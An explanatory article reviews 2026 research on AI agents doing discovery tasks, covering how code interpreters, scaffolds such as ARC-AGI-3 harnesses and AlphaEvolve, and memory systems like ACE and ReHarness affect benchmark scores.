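| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 37.4% | −6.0 |
| o4-mini | 47.8% | 45.1% | −2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 40.9% | −9.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% | 48.1% | −5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.7% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 73.3% | −2.6 |

The declines for Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini are large compared with the variation between the four runs in each condition. The declines for o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are small enough that each could be due to chance. Still, every model that scored above 40% without code did worse with it, and every model that scored below 40% did better.

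Zheng and colleagues think that strong models used code to fit a formula to their data and settled too early on one that was good enough. GPT-4.1 used more of its code for basic arithmetic, which it evidently needed help with, while GPT-5-mini used more for fitting. They also counted words in the models' reasoning that suggest exploration, such as "alternatively", and words that suggest confirmation, such as "verify". When Gemini 2.5 Flash could run code just once, its share of exploratory words dropped sharply, while Qwen3-235B's barely changed. Zheng and colleagues call this evidence correlational. Gemini 2.5 Flash also generated 17,700 tokens per task with code and 32,100 without, so it may have done worse because it reasoned less. That can't explain the declines for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, whose token counts hardly changed.

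A model with a code interpreter can run fewer experiments and still find more laws. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on the simplest version of the tasks, with laws of medium difficulty. With an interpreter, the model averaged 43 measurements instead of 95, but found 9 of 24 laws instead of 4. The agents had ten rounds, so each round spent on code left one fewer for measuring. In another setup, the model proposed formulas and a separate program chose the measurements. With an interpreter, this setup needed about nine measurements and found 43% of the laws. Choosing measurements at random worked about as well as choosing those on which the proposed formulas disagreed most. The setup also gave the model automatic estimates of the exponents, which may explain much of the drop in measurements.

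The benchmark is still not easy for newer models. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, tested three of them in a simple loop of reasoning and action. Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B found 66.5% of the laws, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 46.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 37.7%. All three are small or fast models, so their scores are weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash also scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash did in 2025, which suggests that the two studies used different conditions.

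Yu and colleagues examined 243 runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 25.1% of them, the agent made claims that its own data did not support, for example by misreading a result. In 15.7%, it recognised that a result conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. When a scaffold checked each hypothesis against all earlier experiments, these shares fell to 19.8% and 9.5%, and accuracy rose to 60.9%. The scaffold made other changes too, such as sampling four hypotheses at a time, so the checking accounts for only part of the improvement.

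Judging formulas is also difficult when the data are already available. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gave models existing scientific data and scored the formulas they considered along the way. Weaker models considered formulas as good as the leading models' but submitted worse ones.

### An unexpected movement in a simulated laboratory

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), agents explore simulated scenes with altered physics. In one scene, a hidden force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any movable object pauses that force for ten time steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue ball and planning a collision test when the red ball started moving. It postponed the collision, measured the delay before the red ball moved again, and tested whether pushing the blue ball would restart the delay.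 It worked out the hidden rule from the results. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but continued its planned tests without ever investigating it.

Astra's first observation raised a new question, which it answered with follow-up experiments. In a physical laboratory, it would also have had to consider more ordinary causes, such as a sloping table or an accidental knock.

Even in the simulation, Astra discovered the altered law in only 16.7% of cases when exploring freely. The rate rose to 28.6% when the researchers told it to look for a law, warned it that the physics might be altered and gave it a clue about the scene. With this help, it also needed fewer turns, 30.9 on average instead of 39.3, while the share of its claims with experimental support stayed the same. Astra may therefore have needed more help deciding what to investigate than running the experiments, although the clue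 may have given away part of the answer.

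## How much does the scaffold change what a model can find out?

A scaffold can make a large difference because it determines which results stay in the model's context and how many attempts the model gets. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games in two scaffolds. The model's weights were the same in both, but its best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

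### What each part of a scaffold does

Suppose an agent has to find out why a company's nightly backup fails. In each round of its loop, it changes a setting, runs the backup and reads the log.

After thirty rounds, the logs may no longer fit into the context. Some scaffolds then truncate the logs by deleting the oldest text. If the agent found in round two that the disk had enough space, it loses that result and may test the disk again. Other scaffolds use context compaction, which replaces the older text with a summary, often written by the model itself. The summary will probably include a short finding such as "the disk has space", but it may omit a warning that seemed unimportant in round two. The agent can't recover that warning unless the scaffold saved the full log elsewhere.

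Retries and parallel attempts both add trials. For a retry, the scaffold restores the server to its original state and the agent starts again. The agent has more evidence than before only if its new context includes the record of the first attempt. Parallel attempts run at the same time on separate copies of the server. They finish sooner than retries, but one agent can't use what another has found unless the scaffold passes messages between them.

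Several attempts may produce different proposed repairs, so the scaffold needs a way to select one. A program can run the backup with each repair and keep one that works. Without such a test, the scaffold may take the most common answer or ask another model to choose.

A scaffold can also divide the work among several agents, for example by giving the network logs to one and the disk logs to another. Together they can read more than fits into one context. But the coordinating agent normally sees only their reports, so it may miss that a network error and a disk error always occur in the same minute.

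### Twenty attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 10% of independent attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

But even after 20 failures, the 21st attempt still succeeds only 10% of the time.

The 88% is useful only if a checker can recognise a successful attempt, since an answer picked at random from the 20 is right only 10% of the time. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. In 100 attempts, it would accept ten correct answers and nine wrong ones on average, so only 53% of accepted answers would be correct. More attempts would produce more accepted answers without changing that percentage. If the checker accepted only 1% of the wrong answers, about 92% of accepted answers would be correct.

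A majority vote over a model's answers needs no checker, but it works only if the correct answer is the most common one. If the model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, extra attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

The calculation also assumes that the 10% success rate applies to this particular problem. If it is an average over many problems, and the model always solves one in ten and never solves the others, the model will still solve only 10% of them after 20 attempts at each.

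### AlphaEvolve and building on the best attempt

Selection achieves more when later attempts start from earlier successes. Suppose a program needs five improvements, and the model has a 10% chance of making each one in a given attempt. Its chance of making all five in a single attempt is one in 100,000. If a checker can recognise each improvement and the scaffold saves it, the model needs about ten attempts per improvement, or about 50 in total. The scaffold lets the model solve a problem it would otherwise almost never solve, without making it any better at programming.

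To use AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, a person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each program. In each round, the scaffold builds a prompt from earlier programs and their scores, which it keeps in a database. A Gemini model proposes changes, the evaluator runs the new program, and the scaffold adds promising results to the database. The database also keeps programs that differ from the current best one, because a weaker program may be a better starting point for later improvements.

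One of AlphaEvolve's results was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Saving one multiplication matters because software can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 grid of blocks, and it then saves a multiplication of whole blocks. The evaluator could check every proposed method exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a model judging its own work. In DeepMind's tests, a version that kept giving the model the original program instead of improved ones did worse, so repeated sampling alone doesn't explain AlphaEvolve's results.

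Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). They report that it matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The Gemini models' weights stay fixed during the search, whereas TTT-Discover, a later system, also trains the model as it searches.

### Games without instructions

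AlphaEvolve can make many failed attempts because running a program takes little compute, but in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, every unnecessary action lowers the score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark as a set of simple video games on a 64×64 grid with 16 colors. The agent can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the aim, so it has to play to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what it could have learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

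The score for each completed level compares the agent with people who were also playing for the first time:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level, and a is the number of actions the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Very efficient play can score slightly above 100%. Reasoning and tool calls between moves don't count as actions.

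Later levels have more weight. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 20 actions, and the agent completes the first three in 20, 40 and 25 actions before getting stuck. Its scores on those levels are 100%, 25% and 64%. The levels have weights of 1, 2 and 3 out of 15, so the agent scores 22.8% for the game. If it had matched the baseline on all three levels, it would have scored 40%.

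ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. It accepted a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level, so a typical person may not solve them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

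Leading models could hardly play the games at first. ARC Prize (2026) reported a single score of 0.26% for frontier AI when it announced the benchmark on 25 March. The April revision of its paper lists 0.50% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok-4.20. The foundation gave the models no tools and only a few sentences of instructions, which told them to win and to reply with an action.

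The foundation kept custom scaffolds off its official leaderboard because of an early experiment. It hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set. With one of them, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The model could therefore read the grid and play, at least in the first game, but the strategy people had built into the scaffold didn't work in the second.

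### What GPT-6 Astra kept between moves

In July 2026, OpenAI argued that the official scaffold was limiting its models' performance. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI found that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI made both changes at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

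ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September. In the Standard harness, every provider's model has the same minimal interface and can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features of OpenAI's own interface that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compact long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort.

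| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This is only a guess, but a model without hidden reasoning may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. That would fit OpenAI's explanation.

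The higher scores didn't come from extra trials. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The best-scoring adapter run cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100 for the best run in the Standard harness.

OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describing Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to a comparison that spread at the time, including in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI says evaluations should use the settings of its products. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, one to compare models under the same conditions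 and the other to show what a model can do with its provider's own features.

Both scores depend on the scaffold as well as the weights. The Standard score is the better guide to how Astra compares with other companies' models. The adapter score tells developers more about what Astra can do in practice, because any developer can use the adapter's features and nobody wrote them for these games. The adapter also lets the model remember why it made its last move, as the human players could. But both scores come from games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

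Later models show the same gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports December results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness, which gives every model the same interface. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The two models were therefore 2.5 points apart with adapters and 20.5 points apart in the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%.

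ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold with a sandbox for running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. A system called Schema makes this procedure compulsory. The model must write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against the moves so far, and use it to plan its next moves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% in the official scaffold.

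Part of that improvement comes from selection, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. ARC Prize has not verified the result and warns that scores on the public games are weak evidence because developers can study those games in advance. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

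### Scaffolds that require hypothesis tests

Schema tests its hypotheses by running them as programs. Other scaffolds also make the model state a hypothesis, but they differ in how they check it.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) leaves that decision to conventional statistics. In one task, the agent has to find a formula that predicts the speed of a chemical reaction from seven inputs, such as temperature and the concentrations of the substances. A language model proposes formulas. Other software fits their constants to the data, uses Bayes' rule to give each formula a probability, and chooses an experiment for which the formulas predict different results. If even the best formula predicts badly, the language model receives the data and proposes new ones.

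Suppose two formulas for the speed at concentration C are 10C/(1 + C) and 5√C. Both predict a speed of 5 when C is 1, so a measurement there can't show which is right. When C is 100, they predict 9.9 and 50, so a single measurement will usually be enough to choose between them, even with some noise.

Murphy compared this agent with LLM-AutoSciLab, another discovery system, using GPT-5.6 Luna in both. After 15 experiments on a reaction affected by temperature and an inhibitor, Model Discovery Agent's error was 0.033, below the pass mark of 0.05, while LLM-AutoSciLab's was 0.750. On a simpler reaction, both passed, with errors of 0.002 and 0.011. On a third, Model Discovery Agent failed with an error of 0.115, while LLM-AutoSciLab passed with 0.018. The true formula for that reaction was a power of the concentration, but Model Discovery Agent chose one that levels off at high concentrations.

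These three reactions are illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate an average gain. They also compare two procedures rather than the same model with and without a procedure. Murphy reports that the agent needed fewer experiments than the alternatives across several kinds of task. The agent's choice of experiments may not be the main reason, since random measurements did about as well in Mandve and Fernando's tests.

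EvoBelief relies on repeated confirmation instead of calculated probabilities. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, write each hypothesis in the form

condition and action ⇒ result

In the paper's example, an agent expects a compound to stay stable up to 120 °C, but it decomposes at 100 °C. The temperature, the heating time or the vessel could be the cause, so the agent may keep a hypothesis for each until an experiment separates them. A hypothesis can influence the agent's plans only after it has support from enough different tests, objects and episodes. The event that suggested it is never enough. If the agent succeeds because it relied on a rule, that success doesn't count as new evidence for the rule. Counterexamples can narrow a rule or remove it from use.

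The best control is the same system prevented from using any learned rules. The table also includes a plain loop of reasoning and action, and WorldEvolver, which also learns from failed predictions but has no such validation procedure. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, and ScienceWorld is the text game that Kwon and colleagues also used. All figures are success rates for systems run without an additional memory of past actions.

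| | Plain loop | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief without learned rules | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.6% | 35.1% | 42.5% | 66.4% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 46.3% | 61.9% | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.6% | 52.2% | 46.7% | 64.4% |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 65.6% | 53.3% | 71.1% |

EvoBelief's learned rules added 24 and 31 points on ALFWorld and 18 points for each model on ScienceWorld, compared with the same system without rules. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, though. With Haiku 4.5 on ScienceWorld, EvoBelief beat the plain loop by only 9 points, because the version without rules did worse than the plain loop.

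Strict validation doesn't account for the whole gain either. When every method also had a memory of past actions, EvoBelief's lead over WorldEvolver with GPT-5.4 fell to about 4.5 points on each benchmark. The agents attempted each task only once, so differences of that size could be due to chance. EvoBelief had a much clearer advantage in a simulated reactor laboratory where the agent had to discover numerical laws. It completed 83.3% of the normal tasks and 58.3% of the hard ones, while none of the baselines tested completed any.

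In EpiCompass, Yu and colleagues' scaffold for audited exploration, the language model itself judges the hypotheses. The scaffold keeps them in a tree and labels every experiment as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. After each result, the scaffold updates these labels and the model updates its confidence in each hypothesis. Contradictions also show where none of the current hypotheses is adequate, which guides the next proposals. When the agent first submits an answer, the scaffold shows it the whole tree. The agent can then confirm the answer, revise it or, if its budget allows, run more experiments.

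Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 14-point gain on altered physical laws was measured against a plain loop. Yu and colleagues also compared EpiCompass with two other scaffolds, one that samples four hypotheses at a time and one that tries to refute the current hypothesis before submission. EpiCompass improved accuracy over the strongest alternative in each setting by 19.9% on the physical laws and 21.0% on chemical reactions for the models that gained most. These gains are relative, so a 20% improvement on a score of 50% would be ten points.

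All the scaffolds in that comparison had the same limits on experiments, so EpiCompass's advantage did not come from collecting more data. However, it made extra calls to the model to update beliefs and review the tree, and that computation may explain some of the advantage.

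## Can notes and stored memory carry lessons from one task to the next?

Stored notes can carry lessons from one task to the next, but an agent often does at least as well with a plain record of everything that happened. In Continual Learning Bench, the June 2026 benchmark that includes the cryptic product database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement with its full history and 18.2% with a notepad. In October 2026, a system that corrects its notes when they prove misleading did better on average than full history.

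### From an attempt to a stored lesson

Suppose an agent files expense claims for a company. On Monday, the accounting system rejects a claim for a hotel bill because it has no cost centre, a code for the department that pays. The agent looks up the code and the system accepts the claim.

For this to help on Thursday, the scaffold first has to record the attempt, including the error message, and then select what to keep. A scaffold that keeps only successes might save the accepted claim and drop the rejection that explains it. Next, a model summarises the record in a note, such as "hotel claims need a cost centre". On Thursday, the scaffold has to retrieve the note. Retrieval software usually turns the new task and the stored items into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the items closest to the task. The system should revise the note if train tickets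 turn out to need a cost centre too, and delete it if the company abolishes cost centres.

Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) is an early example of written reflections. After a failed attempt, a language model writes down what went wrong, and the scaffold adds this text to the context for the next attempt. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) argues that Reflexion and similar methods build context for single interactions, which prevents knowledge from accumulating over the long term.

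Voyager, also from 2023, played the video game Minecraft by writing code. When a program achieved its goal, such as making a tool, Voyager added it to a library with a description. For later tasks, it could retrieve the program and use it as part of a longer one. An agent can check a stored program by running it, whereas a written reflection may sound right and still be wrong.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, which combines advice and code in a growing list called a playbook. Each entry contains one strategy, fact or common mistake, with counts of how often it has helped or done harm. A model acting as "generator" attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or misleading. A "reflector" draws lessons from the attempt, and a "curator" turns them into a few new or changed entries. Ordinary software then merges these into the playbook and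 removes near-duplicates.

ACE changes individual entries because a model that rewrites all its notes at once can destroy them. Zhang and colleagues observed this in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet. After 60 steps, its notes were 18,282 tokens long and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes. ACE avoided this collapse and beat the other methods on agent tasks by 10.6% on average.

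### Six domains with something hidden to learn

ACE did much worse on Continual Learning Bench. Asawa and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the tasks in each domain share a hidden structure, which the model can't know from training and has to discover as it works. Two or three experts reviewed each domain to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

| Domain | What the agent does | What it can learn |
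|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | Reports the occupied channels after each of 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including those that are silent for now |
| Software | Fixes 19 bugs in two Python projects | Where the important code is and how to test it |
| Epidemiology | Estimates survival for 36 patient groups from 20 sets of data on a fictional disease | Which factors affect survival in every study |
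| Database | Answers 40 questions about product reviews | How the tables are laid out and what the columns mean |
| Poker | Plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed strategies | How each opponent plays |
| Sales | Makes 12 five-year forecasts for furniture shops | How fast demand grows for each kind of product |

The benchmark's main measure is normalized gain:

normalized gain = (stateful reward − stateless reward) / (maximum reward − stateless reward)

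In the database domain, the maximum reward is 1. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 per question when it kept its history and 0.205 when it started each question fresh. Its normalized gain was therefore (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or 43.6%, the best result in that domain. A negative gain would mean that experience had made the agent worse. An agent can't reach 100% in practice, because it would have to answer even the first question without exploring the database.

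### Full history against shorter notes

Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times on all six domains. With full history, the agent sees the entire record of its earlier tasks unless that record outgrows the context window. With the notepad, the model keeps its own notes, and the scaffold inserts them at the start of each step. The published totals are enough to calculate normalized gain for each domain, and averaging these figures gives the paper's overall results.

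| | Sonnet 4.6, full history | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, full history | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 24.0% | 23.1% | 37.6% | 0.0% |
| Software | 22.6% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 17.6% |
| Epidemiology | 6.9% | 16.5% | −1.6% | 13.4% |
| Database | 25.3% | 11.2% | 24.2% | 6.9% |
| Poker | 2.8% | −24.5% | −3.8% | 0.2% |
| Sales | 70.9% | 75.0% | 56.7% | 13.4% |
| Average, with 95% interval | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 8.6% ± 2.5 |
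| Cost of a full run | $30.40 | $31.50 | $18.40 | $62.80 |

For Sonnet 4.6, full history beat the notepad by 7.2 points. The margin of error is about 5 points, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference. But poker accounts for 4.6 of the 7.2 points, and the notepad had the higher gain in epidemiology and sales. The intervals are also too narrow because they leave out random variation in the stateless baselines, each of which Asawa and colleagues ran only once.

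A system can show a high gain and still perform badly. In epidemiology, a score of zero corresponds to predicting the study's average survival for every patient group. The notepad system scored far below zero without its notes and was still below zero with them, so even after a gain of 16.5% it did worse than predicting the average. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalized reward, where zero is GPT-5.4's performance without history. On that scale, Sonnet 4.6 scored 22.3% with full history and 3.5% with the notepad.

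ACE cost more than three times as much as full history with the same model and achieved less than half the gain, although the size of the difference in gain is uncertain because the interval for GPT-5.4 with full history is wide. In radio monitoring, ACE's playbook produced almost no gain. That domain requires an exact list of frequencies, which general advice can't replace, but Asawa and colleagues do not test whether this explains the result.

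Asawa and colleagues conclude that full history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but this doesn't hold for every pairing of model and memory system. With GPT-5.4, a system called Mem0, which extracts short facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, gained 20.2% ± 5.9 at about the same cost as full history. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 9.4% with the notepad and 6.2% with full history. The benchmark also suits full history because its domains have at most 120 tasks each, whereas an agent that had worked for a year could not fit its whole history into its context.

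### When the database changes

In the database domain, an early discovery can save work for the rest of the run. For example, the eighth question asks how many electronics purchases are verified. An agent that has already learned that the electronics reviews are in the table `g2_reviews`, and that the `vrf` column marks verified purchases, needs one query instead of two or three.

After question 20, Asawa and colleagues change the database without telling the agent. They rename one table, which is easy to notice because a query using the old name fails. They also add a column of updated electronics prices, `prc_v2`, but leave the old `prc` column in place. A query on `prc` still runs and returns a plausible price, so the agent gets no error showing that its lesson is out of date.

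To measure how systems handle such changes, Asawa and colleagues divide normalized gain into two parts. Stability is the part earned on the first task after each change, when the agent can use only its earlier experience. Plasticity is the part earned on the tasks that follow, when the agent can also learn from the new conditions. An agent that keeps applying old lessons may have negative stability and still recover through plasticity.

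Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the highest stability but adapted less well afterwards. Full history and Claude Code had the highest plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability, so nearly all their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. But these results come from very few tasks. The stability measure also includes the first question of a run, when the agent has no history yet, so in the database domain only question 21 provides real information about stability.

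### When a summary should help, and why it often doesn't

A summary should work better than the full record when the record is too long for the context window, or when it contains so much irrelevant detail that the model overlooks what matters. A summary should also work well when the lesson is short and lasting, such as "electronics prices are in cents". But its writer has to decide what is important before knowing the next task, while a model with the full record can decide after seeing the task.

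Summarising, like context compaction, can lose details the agent later needs, as in the collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122. A memory with a size limit can also lose them. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents recalled facts from earlier sessions. The built-in memory of Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, rejects new facts once it is full. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 51% of the questions correctly with Hermes's built-in memory and 91% with Claude Code's. Adding an external memory without that limit raised the Hermes score to 74%.

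A note can also turn a single event into a general rule. In the sales domain, an agent twice gave its latest score more weight than everything it had seen before. It first concluded that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed in New York, so it forecast about 228 sales a year with no growth. When the next score was slightly lower, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five years.

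Useful notes don't help if the agent doesn't apply them. In the epidemiology task, each study measures only some of the factors that define the 36 patient groups, so the agent has to estimate the others from what it learned in earlier studies. Asawa and colleagues describe one agent that had relevant information in its notepad but decided that 28 of the groups did not apply to the current study. It submitted the same survival figures for all 28 and earned almost no reward.

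Even when the history is short, neither the full record nor a written summary is consistently better. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents completed two simple household tasks in a simulation before attempting a harder one that combined similar steps. Averaged over eight combinations of agent and model, they succeeded in 8% of the harder tasks without practice, 35% with the full record of it, and 30% with a written summary. The record worked better in five combinations and the summary in three. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the model, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, succeeded in 52% of the harder tasks with the record and 26% with the summary. With the same model, Hermes succeeded in 16% with the record and 34% with the summary.

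### How a wrong lesson spreads

A note written after the first task can affect every later one, so small differences early in a run can grow. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* by repeating each experiment three times. They tested two memory systems with GPT-5-mini on three collections of web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory stores step-by-step procedures from successful attempts and shows the agent all of them. ReasoningBank stores more general lessons from successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones.

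Across 12 groups of tasks and two memory systems, the standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 of 24 cases, lower in five and unchanged in two. On WebArena's map tasks, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 2.8 points to 8.3 with ReasoningBank. A standard deviation calculated from three runs is very uncertain, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single increase. Most earlier studies of web agents reported results from a single run, and with this much variation between runs, a gain of a few points in such a study may be due to chance.

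The order of the tasks mattered even more. The default order tends to put easier tasks first. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of the agent without memory on three task sequences, averaged over 30 tasks at a time. In two of the three, it started at around 75% and later fell below 40%. The table shows average success on all 812 WebArena tasks.

| | Default order | First random order | Second random order |
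|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

The agent without memory solved 54.8% of the tasks. ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in the default order, which was not statistically significant, and lost an average of 4.5 points in random order. An agent that starts with easy tasks may fill its memory with sound lessons before it meets difficult tasks. But random order did no such harm on VisualWebArena, a related collection in which the agent also has to interpret images. ReasoningBank did slightly better there than no memory in all three orders.

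Ye and colleagues read some of the notes to find out what had gone wrong. ReasoningBank's notes often recommended using the websites' programming interfaces, although the agent could only click and type in a browser. Other notes advised asking the user for confirmation, but the tests had no user to reply, so an agent could be left waiting until its time ran out. In one task, someone who ground their teeth asked to see something that might help. The correct response was to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but the agent recommended seeing a dentist. After failing the task, it stored a lesson about collecting patient details before giving medical advice.

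The map tasks give the clearest case of a lesson spreading. When the map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent stored the method in memory as a success. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the formula in later tasks instead of the website's route planner.

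Ye and colleagues then gave the note-writing model more information: the scoring criteria, error messages from the browser, and an instruction not to recommend unavailable actions. The success rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first random order and by 1.1 points in the second, but both remained below the 54.8% achieved without memory, so missing information explains only part of the problem. An agent in ordinary use would also rarely have the scoring criteria.

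Memory can be more reliable than this. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, reports three runs each of two versions of Hermes. Experience raised their scores by an average of 0.13 and 0.15, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.06, so the gains were well above the variation between runs. They were concentrated in certain skills, though. The standard version gained 0.26 on memory tasks but only 0.05 on tasks that required it to learn a procedure.

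### Correcting notes after use

Most memory systems write a note after one task and retrieve it for another, but don't check whether it helped. ReHarness, which Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning*, adds that check. For each new task, it retrieves the five most relevant notes. After the task, a model compares each note with the attempt it came from and with the new result, and rewrites the note if it was misleading. ReHarness then writes a note about the latest attempt.

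Suppose an agent sorts 3, 7 and 4 from largest to smallest and stores the note "put larger numbers first". The next task asks for the smallest first, and the note leads to a mistake. A system that only adds notes would store a second, contradictory one, and might retrieve the first again later. ReHarness changes the first note to "put larger numbers first if the order is descending", adding a condition that was in the original task but missing from the note. Anything added to a note must come from the attempt that produced the note, so that the system can't copy the answer to the latest task into an old note.

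Xiao and colleagues show the same process in the database domain. Claude Opus 4.8 had stored a note that prices came from `prc`. On question 23, it checked only that column and got the answer wrong, because the correct price was in `prc_v2`. ReHarness then rewrote the note as an instruction to list all the columns that look like prices. Two questions later, the agent checked both columns and answered correctly after two queries.

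On Continual Learning Bench, Opus 4.8 did better with ReHarness than with full history only when ReHarness revised its notes. Its normalized gain was 21.7% with revision, 19.1% with full history, and 14.4% when ReHarness wrote notes but never revised them. The advantage over full history was small for GPT-5.5 (31.7% against 29.9%) and absent for Gemini 3.7 Flash (23.3% against 23.4%). Across all three benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues used, ReHarness averaged 24.0% and full history 16.4%. Much of that lead comes from MemoryArena, a set of linked tasks such as planning a trip and shopping, where Opus 4.8 gained 30.5% with ReHarness and 8.2% with full history.

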